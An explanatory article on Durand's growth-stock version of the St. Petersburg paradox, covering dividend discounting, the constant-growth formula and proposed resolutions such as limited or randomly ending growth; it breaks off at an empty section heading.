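# Durand's growth-stock version of the St. Petersburg paradox and its resolutions

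## What is the Petersburg game, and how do dividends give a share its value?

The growth-stock version of the St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in valuing company shares. A standard way to price a share is to add up all its future dividends, each discounted for the time until it is paid. If the dividends grow forever at a rate equal to or above the discount rate, the sum is infinite, and so is the price this method gives. The American economist David Durand pointed out in "Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox" (*Journal of Finance*, September 1957) that this sum has the same form as the one in an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin-tossing game. Chew (2022), in *St Petersburg Paradox*, reprints an abridged version of Durand's article.

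### The coin game

Nicolas Bernoulli, a professor of law at Basel, posed the puzzle to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713, as the last of five problems. The game got its name from Petersburg, where the Imperial Academy of Sciences published a Latin paper on it by Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The English translation is Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*.

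Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat, a gold coin of the time, if heads comes on the first toss, 2 ducats if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling for each further toss. The problem is to work out how much Paul's position in this game is worth.

Mathematicians of the day had a settled way to answer such questions. They multiplied each possible payment by its probability and added up the results. The total is the expected value of the game, and they took it to be what the game was worth to anybody, rich or poor. For the Petersburg game the calculation runs like this:

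| First heads on toss | Prize in ducats | Probability | Prize × probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 10 | 512 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/2 | 10 |
| n | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2ⁿ | 1/2 | n/2 |

Every row adds half a ducat to the expected value, because each further toss doubles the prize and halves the chance of winning it. So if Peter and Paul agree to stop after n tosses, with no prize if heads has not appeared by then, the game has an expected value of n/2 ducats. The expected value grows slowly, reaching 20 ducats only when the game allows 40 tosses. The fortieth toss adds half a ducat because it gives Paul less than one chance in a trillion of winning about 550 billion ducats.

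The actual rules set no limit on the number of tosses, so the expected value is infinite. Paul's prize is still a finite number of ducats, because heads turns up sooner or later with probability 1. But by the standard of expected value, no entrance fee is too high. If Peter asks for a million ducats, a game limited to just over two million tosses already has an expected value above the fee, and the unlimited game has a higher one still.

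Hardly anyone would pay anything near such a fee. Nicolas Bernoulli thought that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell Paul's position for 20 ducats. A player who pays 20 ducats comes out ahead only if the first five tosses are all tails, so he loses money in 31 games out of 32, and in half of all games he gets back a single ducat. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*, say typical players will pay between 2 and 25 dollars. They use a version in which the prizes start at 2 instead of 1, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Each row then adds a whole unit, and the total is still infinite.

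The paradox is that the rule looked sound, yet refusing to follow it looks equally sound. Daniel Bernoulli, and the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer some years before him, thought the rule was at fault. They argued that a person should weigh money by its usefulness, and on that basis they calculated small finite fees.

### What a future payment is worth today

Durand also uses the ordinary arithmetic of interest. A person who has 100 dollars now can lend it at 7 percent and have 107 dollars in a year. So 107 dollars due in a year is worth 100 dollars now, and 100 dollars due in a year has a present value of 100/1.07, or 93.46 dollars. In general, the present value of a sum due in one year is that sum divided by 1 + i, where i is the discount rate. The economist Irving Fisher gave the rule in this form in *The nature of capital and income*. Each further year divides the value by 1 + i again.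 At 7 percent, 100 dollars is worth 50.83 dollars today if it is due in ten years, 3.39 dollars if due in fifty, and less than 12 cents if due in a hundred.

Rubinstein (2006), in *A History of the Theory of Investments*, traces the idea to Fibonacci's *Liber Abaci* of 1202, which compares paying a soldier 300 bezants a year in quarterly instalments of 75 with paying him the whole sum at the year's end. If money earns 2 percent a quarter, the soldier should prefer the instalments, because he gets most of his pay sooner.

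Applying the same arithmetic to shares was less obvious, because a share doesn't promise any particular payment. John Burr Williams, a security analyst who had gone to Harvard as a doctoral student to understand the crash of 1929, did it in *The Theory of Investment Value* (1938). He argued that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends, or, in his words, "a stock is worth only what you can get out of it" (quoted in the CFA Institute's *The Theory of Investment Value*, 2012). Earnings that a company keeps and reinvests count only if they lead to higher dividends later. Otherwise, the shareholder has lost them.

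An obvious objection is that most people who buy a share mean to sell it again, and care more about the resale price than about dividends in the next century. Gordon (1959), in *Dividends, Earnings, and Stock Prices*, had a short reply: if the resale price itself depends on the dividends that people expect at that date, it needs no separate treatment. Suppose Paul plans to hold a share for one year. It is worth to him the present value of one dividend plus the present value of next year's price. But next year's buyer will reason in the same way about the second dividend and the price after that, and so on down the line. Put each buyer's sum into the one before it and the resale price moves further and further into the future, leaving only dividends behind. (The step is safe as long as the present value of that ever more distant resale price shrinks towards zero. With very fast growth it may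 not.)

### The constant-growth formula

Take first a company that pays the same dividend, D, every year for ever. The present values of its dividends form a series:

D/(1 + i) + D/(1 + i)² + D/(1 + i)³ + …

Each term is the previous one divided by 1 + i, so the terms shrink by a constant factor and their sum converges to D/i. An endless stream of payments can therefore have a modest price. With i at 7 percent, a dollar a year forever is worth $14.29.

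Most companies hope to increase their dividends, usually by reinvesting part of their earnings. Durand (1957), in *Some Problems of Growth and Appreciation*, a chapter of a book on bank shares, used a simplified case. The company earns a constant rate of return on its book value, which is the shareholders' capital as recorded in its accounts, and pays out a constant fraction of its earnings, the payout ratio p. If each share has a book value of 100 dollars, earns 10 dollars and pays a dividend of 5 dollars, p is one half. The company adds the other 5 dollars to its capital, so next year it earns 10 percent on 105 dollars, or 10.50 dollars, and pays a dividend of 5.25 dollars. Book value, earnings and dividends all rise by 5 percent a year, the growth rate g, and will do so for ever if the rate of return and the payout ratio stay constant.

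With D now standing for the first dividend, which the company pays one year from today, the series becomes:

D/(1 + i) + D(1 + g)/(1 + i)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + i)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by the same number, q = (1 + g)/(1 + i). Growth pushes the next dividend up, discounting pulls it down, and q is the net effect. Mathematicians call this a geometric series, and there is a standard trick for adding it up. Write S for the sum of the first n terms and subtract q times S from it. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving

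S − qS = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 + i).

Since 1 − q equals (i − g)/(1 + i), dividing through gives

S = D(1 − qⁿ)/(i − g).

If g is below i, then q is less than 1, and qⁿ dwindles to nothing as the years go by. What remains is the constant-growth formula:

Price = D/(i − g).

The series has a finite sum only if g is less than i. If g equals i, then q is exactly 1, and the dividend in year 500 has the same present value as the dividend in year 1, namely D/(1 + i). The total after n years is n times that amount, so it grows without limit. If g is above i, each term is larger than the one before, and the total grows even faster. The formula still produces a number in this case, so the error can go unnoticed. With a first dividend of 1 dollar, g at 8 percent and i at 7 percent, it gives a price of minus 100 dollars, although the sum of the series is infinite.

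Problems arise well before g reaches i. Benjamin Graham, the best-known writer on security analysis of the period, worked through the figures in a 1962 passage that Chew reprints with Durand's article. With a discount rate of 7 percent, a growth rate of 5 percent makes a share worth 50 times its dividend, or 33 times its current earnings if the company pays out two thirds of them. The multiple of the dividend rises to 200 at 6.5 percent growth and becomes infinite at 7 percent. Extending Graham's sequence to 6.9 percent gives a multiple of 1,000, so raising the growth forecast from 6.5 percent by four tenths of a percentage point makes the price five times as high. It is hard to believe that any analyst can forecast growth over the whole of the future that accurately.

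By the same arithmetic, faster growth puts more of a share's value in distant dividends. With no growth and a 7 percent discount rate, dividends from beyond the fiftieth year make up about 3 percent of the price. With growth of 5 percent they make up 39 percent. With growth of 6.5 percent they make up 79 percent, so most of the price is for dividends that the buyer will probably not live to receive.

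Finance textbooks usually call this the Gordon formula, after Myron Gordon. Rubinstein considers it a clear case of an idea named after the wrong person, and in *Great Moments in Financial Economics* (2015) he credits the derivation to Williams in 1938. Durand says in a footnote that he first heard of the formula from Volkert Whitbeck and Avram Kisselgoff, then from Gordon and his colleague Eli Shapiro, all of whom wanted to value growth stocks. He found essentially the same result in Williams's book. Williams had distrusted it because growth cannot continue forever, and had worked out an alternative in which growth levels off. Durand also questioned whether the formula suited the fast-growing companies that people most wanted to use it on, because the price approaches infinity as g approaches i.

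### Why the problem came up in 1957

A growth stock is a share in a company whose earnings and dividends investors expect to keep rising quickly. Durand thought an important mark of such a company was its ability to earn more on its capital than the discount rate, which made a dollar it reinvested worth more to shareholders than a dollar it paid out. Bank shares, his subject in the chapter, mostly failed that test, because they had not stayed consistently at or above book value since the early 1930s. He had tried to measure what investors paid for growth in bank shares but found no consistent relation between their prices and the growth of their earnings or dividends.

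Durand's *Journal of Finance* article opens with investors "avidly seeking opportunities for appreciation". Other things being equal, he wrote, a forward-looking investor will prefer a share with growth prospects, but other things are rarely equal. Once the market recognises a company's prospects, it bids up the shares until they look expensive by every conventional standard, with a high price relative to earnings and a low dividend relative to price. The better company may or may not then be the better purchase, and Durand asked whether the market sometimes pays too much for growth.

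Durand saw two obstacles to an answer. The practical one is forecasting the sales, earnings and dividends. The theoretical one, which would remain even if the forecasts were perfect, is how to turn a long series of future dividends into a single price today. He thought people had assumed "altogether too casually" that they could discount every payment at one uniform rate and add up the results. Williams had already suggested using different rates for different payments.

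The sharpest criticism before Durand's came from Clendenin and Van Cleave (1954), whose *Growth and Common Stock Values* showed that a uniform discount rate applied for ever can give an infinite present value. In a passage that Durand quotes, they remarked that they had not yet seen a growth stock on the market at "the price of infinity dollars per share", "but we shall hereafter be watching." They supposed that many investors would discount the large and remote dividends at a higher rate and so reach a finite value. That may well describe what sceptical investors do, but it leaves open why they should and how much higher the rate ought to be.

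Durand commented that the two men could have strengthened a good point if they had noticed how closely their problem resembled the Petersburg game. Both involve a series of ever larger payments, with later payments given less weight, and in both the weighted total can be infinite although no sensible buyer would pay even a large finite price. He then described a coin that turns one problem into the other. Within two months, a footnote in Graham (1957) referred "the philosophically inclined" to Durand's article. If Paul is right to refuse to pay an unlimited fee to play Peter's game, do his reasons also tell him what to pay for a share whose dividends will grow forever?

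## How does a growth stock become a Petersburg game?

Durand's conversion changes two things in Peter's game: the coin, and the way Peter pays.

Durand imagines Peter organising a company, "Peter, Inc.", and offering Paul its shares. Peter now tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability i/(1 + i) and tails with probability 1/(1 + i), so at a discount rate i of 7 percent, heads comes up on about 6.5 percent of tosses. He also pays in instalments instead of giving one prize at the end. Paul gets D if the first toss is tails, another D(1 + g) if the second is also tails, another D(1 + g)² after a third tail, and so on. The first head ends the game, and Paul keeps what he has received, which is nothing if the first toss is heads.

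### Why the two sums are the same

The quickest proof takes the instalments one at a time. Paul receives instalment number t only if the first t tosses are all tails, and the probability of that is 1/(1 + i)ᵗ. The instalment is D(1 + g)ᵗ⁻¹. Its contribution to the expected value of the game is therefore

D(1 + g)ᵗ⁻¹/(1 + i)ᵗ,

which is also the present value of the dividend that a growing company pays in year t. Since this holds for every t, the two series match term by term and have the same total: D/(i − g) if g is below i, and infinity if g equals or exceeds i.

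Eisdorfer and Giaccotto get there by a longer route, which looks more like Bernoulli's calculation because it goes through the possible lengths of the game. A game of n tosses consists of n − 1 tails and then a head, and has probability i/(1 + i)ⁿ. By the time it ends, Peter has paid n − 1 instalments, which come to D[(1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1]/g. Multiply this total by the probability and add up over all n. If g is below i, the (1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹ parts sum to i/(i − g). The −1 parts sum to −1, because the probabilities of all the possible lengths add up to 1. That leaves

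(D/g) × [i/(i − g) − 1] = D/(i − g).

If g is i or more, the first of those sums is infinite, and so is the expected value. The two routes have to agree, because Peter never makes a negative payment and the order in which one adds non-negative numbers makes no difference. (Libor (2011), in *Financial and Economic Aspects of St. Petersburg Paradox*, gives the same double sum but mixes up heads and tails in describing the coin, so that heads both earns a payment and stops the game.)

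### Getting the original game back

If i and g are both 100 percent and D is 1 ducat, the probability of heads is 1/2, so the coin is fair. The instalments are 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on.

| First heads on toss | Bernoulli's prize | Instalments from Peter, Inc. | Their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 + 2 + 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 512 | 1 + 2 + … + 256 | 511 |
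| n | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ⁻² | 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 |

Paul always ends up with exactly one ducat less than in the Petersburg game, so Peter's expected payout is still infinite. Instalment t is 2ᵗ⁻¹ ducats, and Paul has one chance in 2ᵗ of getting it. Each instalment therefore adds half a ducat to the expected value, as each possible outcome does in the Petersburg game.

No real company doubles its dividend every year for ever, but the paradox also arises with slower growth. With i and g both at 7 percent and a first dividend of 1 dollar, each further tail raises the dividend by 7 percent and divides the chance of reaching it by 1.07. Every dividend therefore adds the same 93 cents to the expected value, and the total is again infinite. The likely outcomes are as modest as in Bernoulli's version. In just over half of all games, Paul collects ten dividends or fewer, worth at most $13.82 in total. His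 chance of collecting a hundred dividends, worth about $12,400 in total, is 1 in 868.

### Sure dividends or a random end?

So far i has had two meanings. For the share it was the discount rate, and for the coin it set the chance that the payments stop. Durand describes both. In the certain-dividend version, which he found in Williams, Peter, Inc. pays its rising dividend "for the rest of time". In the chance version it pays until a head turns up, with the same probability of a head every year. Durand calls this a "slightly different assumption". The arithmetic differs only slightly, but Paul is buying something very different, because the dividends could now end in any year.

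On the certain-dividend reading, no payment depends on chance. Somebody will collect the dividend of year 500, and Paul values it at less than its face amount only because it is so far off. The total cash that Peter pays over all time is infinite even without growth, so only discounting can make its value finite.

Under the chance reading, a dollar paid in year 50 counts as a full dollar, with no deduction for waiting, but Peter pays it in only one game out of 29. As in Bernoulli's original coin game, his total payments are certain to be finite, and if their expected value is infinite, it is because of tiny chances of enormous totals.

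Eisdorfer and Giaccotto make the same distinction but apply it confusingly. They write that payments in the original game come with some probability, whereas payments in the modified game are certain but discounted. The modified game they have just defined stops at random, so their remark describes the share better than the coin game.

The discount rate on a real share presumably reflects both impatience and fear that the company will fail. Suppose investors want 4 percent a year for waiting and also see a 2.8 percent chance each year that the dividends stop for good. Each further year then multiplies a dividend's weight by 0.972/1.04, which is almost exactly 1/1.07, the factor for a 7 percent discount rate. Someone who sees only the 7 percent can't tell how much of it comes from each.

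### Close to the threshold

The finite prices just below the threshold are harder to dismiss than an infinite price, which nobody has ever seen, because they look like ordinary valuations. The table assumes a first dividend of 1 dollar. Duration is the average time until the dividends arrive, weighted by their present values. For a share whose dividends grow at a constant rate, it is (1 + i)/(i − g) years.

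| Growth rate | Price at i = 7% | Duration at i = 7%, in years | Price at i = 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14.29 | 15 | $13.33 |
| 5% | $50 | 54 | $40 |
| 6% | $100 | 107 | $67 |
| 6.5% | $200 | 214 | $100 |
| 6.9% | $1,000 | 1,070 | $167 |
| 7% | infinite | infinite | $200 |

By comparison, a ten-year bond that pays 7 percent interest has a duration of about seven and a half years. Against this background, Durand called growth stocks "the ultimate in investments of long duration" in the text that Chew reprints. He thought the usual discount formulas probably worked very well for high-quality, short-term bonds and notes, but became less accurate as quality fell or duration lengthened.

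The last column of the table shows that the choice of discount rate matters more when a buyer must wait longer for the money. Suppose a buyer is unsure whether the right rate is 7 or 7.5 percent. Using the higher rate lowers the value of a one-year note by about half a percent, and the price of a share with no growth by 7 percent. With 6.5 percent growth the price halves, and with 6.9 percent growth it falls by five sixths. The extra half point applies once for every year of waiting, and a growth stock involves far more waiting.

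Half the price of the $200 share comes from dividends after year 148. That half is safe on the certain-dividend reading, but on the chance reading Peter pays it only when the coin shows more than 148 tails in a row, about once in 24,000 games. Unlikely payoffs therefore matter well before g reaches i, while the expected value is still finite.

### How Graham used the warning

Graham's 1962 figures for a 7 percent discount rate come from the chapter "Newer Methods for Valuing Growth Stocks" in *Security Analysis*. Later editions dropped the chapter, according to *Graham's Formula for Valuing Growth Stocks* (Aigner and Schrabmair, 2020). Graham used the figures to explain why analysts had to replace a "pleasingly simple" method with more complicated ones. He thought the method gave fairly plausible results for growth rates up to about 5 percent, but observed that at 7 percent or more it implied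 that "no price would be too much to pay".

The footnote in Graham (1957) that pointed readers to Durand also quotes Durand's conclusion "that the growth-stock problem offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution". Graham still valued shares by formula. The abstract of his article, which the *Financial Analysts Journal* lists as Graham (1995), *Two Illustrative Approaches to Formula Valuations of Common Stocks*, describes two methods. The first values each of the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index from its past profitability, growth, stability and dividend payout, and compares this value with the market price. The second works back from the market price to the growth that the market must be expecting.

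Given the table above, it is sensible to work backwards from the price to the growth rate it implies. The constant-growth formula then gives g = i − D/Price, so near the threshold even a fivefold difference in price corresponds to a small difference in growth. This gives the analyst a specific growth rate to assess instead of an unstable price estimate. The analyst still has to judge whether 6.5 percent growth for ever is believable. As Graham said, the calculation only draws attention to what the market expects.

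### Did technology investors fall into the trap?

Prices of technology shares climbed to very high levels in the late 1990s and began a long fall in early 2000. In *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*, Székely and Richards (2004) retold Durand's argument and concluded from it that investors could have avoided both the rise and the fall "by an analysis and application of the St. Petersburg paradox".

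Libor, who follows them, explains the reasoning. The US Federal Reserve's discount rate was near a historical low, so i was very small. Buyers assumed that a typical technology company would sustain its high growth rate g forever. With g far above i, the formula gave exorbitant valuations, and people who believed them drove prices to extremes.

This argument has several problems. The Federal Reserve's discount rate is what it charges banks for short-term loans, and nobody has to value a risky share at that rate. Nor was the rate at a historical low in the late 1990s. It never fell below 4.5 percent in the second half of the decade, whereas it was 3 percent throughout 1993. A bigger problem is that when g exceeds i, the dividend sum is infinite, so buyers who believed it would have accepted any price and holders who believed it would never have sold. Growth companies also generally pay no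 dividends, as Aigner and Schrabmair point out, and if the first dividend D is zero, the constant-growth formula gives a price of zero. Finally, the argument offers no evidence that buyers did this calculation.

It is more plausible that buyers merely expected fast growth to last much too long. When the growth rate is close to the discount rate, a little too much optimism multiplies the price. Such an expectation would be a forecasting error, which even a careful reader of Durand could make.

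Very high prices could also be defended even when growth stays below the discount rate. *Stock Market Speculation*, a paper from April 2000, uses growth of 14.5 percent and a high discount rate of 15 percent, made up of 5 percent interest and a 10 percent risk premium. The gap is half a point, as in the $200 row of the table, so the price is again 200 times the first dividend. The paper offers this arithmetic, which Graham used as a warning, as a "partial rationalization" of the high prices of internet companies.

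The 2004 article led to a published exchange. The 2005 reply, *Remain Steadfast With the St. Petersburg Paradox to Quantify Irrational Exuberance*, did not soften the article's thesis.

Pastor and Veronesi (2004) argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* that the fall does not necessarily show that the earlier prices were mistaken. (The Nasdaq is the exchange where many of the technology companies traded.) They argued that a company is worth more when its future profitability is more uncertain, and found that the uncertainty needed to explain the peak prices was high but plausible.

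Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price, as the table shows. Suppose investors think a company with a 1-dollar dividend is equally likely to grow at 4 or 6 percent for ever, and i is 7 percent. The share is worth $33 in the first case and $100 in the second, for an average of about $67. If investors were sure of 5 percent growth, it would be worth only $50. The extra $17 arises because the formula gets steeper as growth rises, so an increase in growth adds more to the price than an equal decrease takes away. If investors later learn that growth will be 4 percent, the price will halve, even though they made no mistake in valuing the share at $67.

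The evidence on timing fits this story but does not prove it. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) compared forecast and actual profitability for Nasdaq companies and found that profitability fell strongly as prices collapsed. This is what one would expect if investors were learning bad news, but also if they had been wildly over-optimistic from the start. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that they suddenly noticed a flaw in a formula, since prices could then have dropped while profits held up.

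Cochrane (2002), in *Stocks as Money*, argued that many technology shares were expensive because people wanted them for trading, much as they hold cash for its convenience, rather than for their distant dividends. Buyers would pay extra for shares that were scarce and changed hands quickly. His starting point was Palm, a maker of pocket computers. In March 2000 its parent company, 3Com, sold a small part of it to the public, and for a time the market valued all of 3Com at less than the Palm shares that 3Com still owned. Buyers could have had the same Palm dividends more cheaply by buying 3Com, so even an extreme forecast of Palm's growth can't explain why they bought Palm shares instead.

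The argument from uncertainty can lead back to Durand's problem. If investors see a one-in-a-thousand chance of 7 percent growth forever, the average price is infinite, whatever they expect in the other 999 cases. Uncertainty can explain a high but finite price only if something prevents growth from matching the discount rate permanently.

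## Is it enough that fast growth must end?

The natural reply to Durand is that no company grows fast forever. He collected several versions of this reply, first for the coin game and then for the share, and some are much stronger than others.

### Death, bankruptcy and the end of the Earth

Peter and Paul's mortality does little to lower the game's expected value. The game will stop when one of them dies, as Durand writes in the text that Chew reprints, but if Peter tosses once a second for fifty years, he can make almost 1.6 billion tosses. At half a ducat per toss, the expected value is still nearly 800 million ducats. Mortality matters even less for a share, because a company can outlive its founder and Paul can sell his holding or leave it to his children.

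A much better objection is that Peter's money is limited. Durand calculated that, with a first prize of one dollar, Peter would owe more than the gold reserve in Fort Knox after 35 tails and roughly the national debt after 38. The prize after 38 tails is 2³⁸ dollars, or about $275 billion. Suppose Peter has exactly that much and hands over all of it if the game goes on longer. The 39 prizes he can pay in full each add 50 cents to the expected value, and all the longer games together add another 50 cents. The total is $20, which happens to be the figure at which Nicolas Bernoulli thought a reasonable man would sell his chance to play. Doubling Peter's fortune adds only 50 cents, so a rough estimate of it is enough for Paul to value the game.

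Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, used this kind of doubt to defend expected value. He argued that no rational person would believe the promised payoff, and that this is reason enough to refuse Peter's offer. The absurd conclusion therefore depends on the extra assumption that the gambler is gullible, and the game is no evidence against valuing money at its expected amount. Doubting the payoff is a good reason to turn down any real Peter, but it doesn't settle what the game would be worth if Peter could pay.

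A company's growth also has limits. If a dividend starts at one ten-thousandth of national income and grows by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 3 percent, it exceeds the whole of national income after about 140 years. Durand also mentions the end of the world, which astronomers then expected in about ten billion years. That limit makes every price finite, but it doesn't make the price sensible. If the first dividend is 1 dollar and growth and the discount rate are both 7 percent, each year's dividend has a present value of about 93 cents, so ten billion years of dividends are worth more than nine billion dollars.

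### Growth that levels off

Williams put the slowdown much earlier. In his formulas, dividends rise exponentially for a time and then flatten towards a ceiling. If no dividend exceeds some amount M, the share can't be worth more than a payment of M every year forever, which is worth M/i. At a discount rate of 7 percent, that is about 14 times the ceiling, however fast the dividends grow at first.

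The price is finite if growth eventually settles at a rate below the discount rate i, even without a ceiling. Take a first dividend of $1, a discount rate of 7 percent, and growth of 10 percent over the first ten dividends and 3 percent afterwards. The first ten dividends have a present value of $10.62. The eleventh is $2.43, so by the constant-growth formula a buyer in year 10 would pay 2.43/(0.07 − 0.03), or about $61, for all the dividends that follow. That amount is worth $30.87 today, so the total price is about $41. With twenty years of fast growth the price is about $65, and with thirty it is about $97. If growth were 3 percent from the start, the price would be $25.

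A fixed end date for fast growth gives a finite value, but that value depends heavily on the date. A buyer who pays for twenty years of fast growth and gets ten has paid 57 percent too much. The date matters however distant it is, because each further year of fast growth adds more to the price than the year before.

Eisdorfer and Giaccotto replace a fixed end date for fast growth with a gradual slowdown. Growth may start very high, but competitors keep pulling it back towards a long-run average, which Eisdorfer and Giaccotto expect to be close to the growth rate of the whole economy. Whether the price is finite then depends on the long-run rate, however high current growth is. They call this an indirect solution to the paradox, but it applies the old condition to a different growth rate. Their limit on long-run growth is 7.2 to 15.3 percent in the cases with the quickest slowdown, compared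 with 3.7 percent for constant growth. The 3.7 percent is the riskless interest rate, and the limits are higher because they add a risk premium to it. Without that premium, the limit would be 3.2 percent.

### How long does fast growth last?

The evidence suggests that fast growth usually ends early. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), by Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, found no more persistence in companies' long-term earnings growth than chance would produce. Few companies grew fast for years, and analysts' growth forecasts were too optimistic and of little help in identifying them.

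Profitability also tends to fall back after a good spell. Pastor and Veronesi (2002), in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability*, estimated how quickly the profitability of 4,571 companies returned to each company's own average. At the median speed, half of any gap between a company's profitability and its average closes in less than two years. Because that average may itself be high, this is better evidence against long spurts of unusual profitability than against some companies staying more profitable than others.

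Some industries have stayed highly profitable for decades. In their article on Nasdaq prices, Pastor and Veronesi report that the American pharmaceutical companies of 1954 earned an average of 25 percent a year on book value over the next 45 years. Makers of sweets and soft drinks earned 24 percent over 36 years, and tobacco companies 22 percent. Pastor and Veronesi warn against reading too much into such anecdotes. They picked these industries knowing how well they had done, which an investor in 1954 could not have known.

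This evidence makes thirty years of 10 percent growth a bold forecast for any particular company, but it does not show when a company's growth will end. In March 2000, analysts expected the earnings of Nasdaq companies to grow by an average of 28.8 percent a year over the long term. The companies' combined return on book value fell from 9 percent in 1999 to minus 3 percent in 2000.

### An end that comes at random

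Since nobody knows the date, it seems more realistic to let fast growth stop at random. Suppose there is a chance h each year that it stops. Peter then pays dividend number t at its full fast-growth size with probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, and the expected present value of that payment is

D[(1 + g)(1 − h)]ᵗ⁻¹/(1 + i)ᵗ.

This is the familiar growth series with (1 + g)(1 − h) in place of 1 + g. It has a finite sum only if

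(1 + g)(1 − h) < 1 + i.

With g at 10 percent and i at 7 percent, h must be above about 2.7 percent for the share's value to be finite. If h is 2 percent, fast growth is certain to stop, after 50 years on average and within 35 years in about half of all cases. But the expected fast-growth dividend still rises by 7.8 percent a year, which is more than the 7 percent discount rate, so the share's value is infinite.

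The next table compares a known end date for fast growth with a random one that has the same average. In both columns, the first dividend is 1 dollar and growth drops from 10 to 3 percent.

| Average length of fast growth | Price with a known end date | Price with a random end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $41 | $45 |
| 20 years | $65 | $92 |
| 30 years | $97 | $279 |
| 50 years | $193 | infinite |

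The random end gives a higher price because an extra year of fast growth adds more than a missing year takes away. As the average run lengthens, more of the price comes from very long runs that hardly ever happen. The Petersburg game also gets its value from rare long runs, and it too is certain to end. The price is guaranteed to be finite if fast growth has a latest possible end date, or if the yearly chance of stopping eventually rises above 2.7 percent and stays there.

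Pastor and Veronesi use both kinds of ending. In the 2002 paper, competition eliminates a company's excess profits by a known date, so the value is finite at any growth rate. In the Nasdaq article, competition arrives at random, and their proof requires the assumption that the chance of this outweighs the discounted growth. They set that chance at one in twenty a year, which would be enough in the example above.

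Their results also depend on how long they assume Nasdaq companies stay more profitable than others. With a return of 3 percentage points for bearing stock market risk, they can match Nasdaq's peak price and its volatility if investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn about 3 points more than other companies until competition arrived, on average after 20 years. Investors must have expected 5 extra points if competition takes 15 years to arrive, and about 2 if it takes 25.

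### A small chance of permanent growth

A buyer may also be unsure whether growth will ever slow. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent growth at the discount rate then makes the average price infinite. In the appendix to the Nasdaq article, Pastor and Veronesi have to rule out such growth rates by assumption. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Learning, Structural Instability and Present Value Calculations*, show that the problem arises however small the probability is.

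Their more surprising result is about investors who estimate growth from past dividends. If the possible errors in that estimate follow a normal curve, which has no upper end, the expected dividend t years ahead contains the factor exp(s²t²/2), where s is the standard error of the estimated growth rate. Discounting shrinks a payment by a constant percentage each year, but the exponent in this factor grows with t², so the factor eventually grows faster than discounting can offset.

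Suppose the best estimate of growth is 3 percent, the standard error is one percentage point and the discount rate is 7 percent, all compounded continuously. The chance that true growth is 7 percent or more is about one in 32,000. The present value of each year's expected dividend falls for 400 years and then rises without limit. A longer record of past growth reduces the standard error and postpones the turning point, but no finite record removes it.

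A buyer who multiplies payments by their probabilities can't ignore what might happen after the year 2400 just because it is very unlikely, even though it would be odd to pay more for a share because of it. In this example, the first 400 years of dividends are worth less than 30 times the current dividend, and a buyer who stopped counting there would see nothing unusual. Shapley's gambler can't ignore small probabilities either. If he sees one chance in a million that Peter can pay any sum, however large, the expected value of the game is still infinite.

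Pesaran and colleagues try to avoid an infinite price by assuming a different kind of growth. If the dividend starts at D and rises by a fixed amount k each year, instead of a fixed percentage, the price is D/i + k/i², which is finite for every k. At a discount rate i of 7 percent, a dividend that starts at 1 dollar and rises by 10 cents a year forever is worth about $35. Its growth rate starts at 10 percent but falls below 7 percent within five years. Because the price is linear in k, it stays finite when k is uncertain, provided the average of k is finite.

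They also question whether any single growth process lasts. They found that the pattern of growth in American dividends changed five times between 1872 and 2003, including three times between 1911 and 1930. This is good evidence against extending one estimated rate for centuries. It doesn't show that the rate can never stay above i, and the infinite term remains unless the probability of that is exactly zero.

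### The return that permanent growth requires

Durand had an economic reason to think such growth was impossible, not just unlikely. A company that grows by reinvesting its earnings grows at a rate g equal to (1 − p) times its return on capital, where p is the payout ratio. For g to be at least i, the return on capital must be at least i/(1 − p). If i is 7 percent, a company that pays out half its earnings needs a return of 14 percent, and one that pays out two thirds needs 21 percent.

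The company must also earn this on ever larger amounts of new money. At 7 percent growth, its capital doubles about every ten years and is 868 times as large after a century. In economic theory, investors move money into any business that earns more than the going rate until the return on further investment falls to that rate. Durand asked how Peter, Inc. could keep investing more capital and still earn more than everybody else. If its return falls to i, its growth rate falls to (1 − p)i, which is below i for any company that pays a dividend. The price is then finite without any special assumption about dates.

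The pharmaceutical, soft-drink and tobacco companies all earned returns of more than 21 percent for decades, so competition can be slow to reduce high returns. But these figures probably overstate the return on new investment, because they average over old and new capital and because the accounts often leave out intangible assets such as patents and brands, which makes the recorded capital too small.

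Durand presented the argument cautiously, as an anomaly "at least for the equilibrium theorist". He concluded that a growth stock is a business that can invest a limited amount of capital at unusually high returns, where "limited" means finite but not necessarily small. The appraiser's main task is then to estimate how long the unusual returns will last, which means choosing among dates like those that gave $41, $65 and $97. The argument rules out permanent growth at the discount rate, but it can't be used to work out how soon competition will arrive. If competition arrives at random and its chance of arriving each year is too small, the calculated price is still infinite.

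### Who can afford the share?

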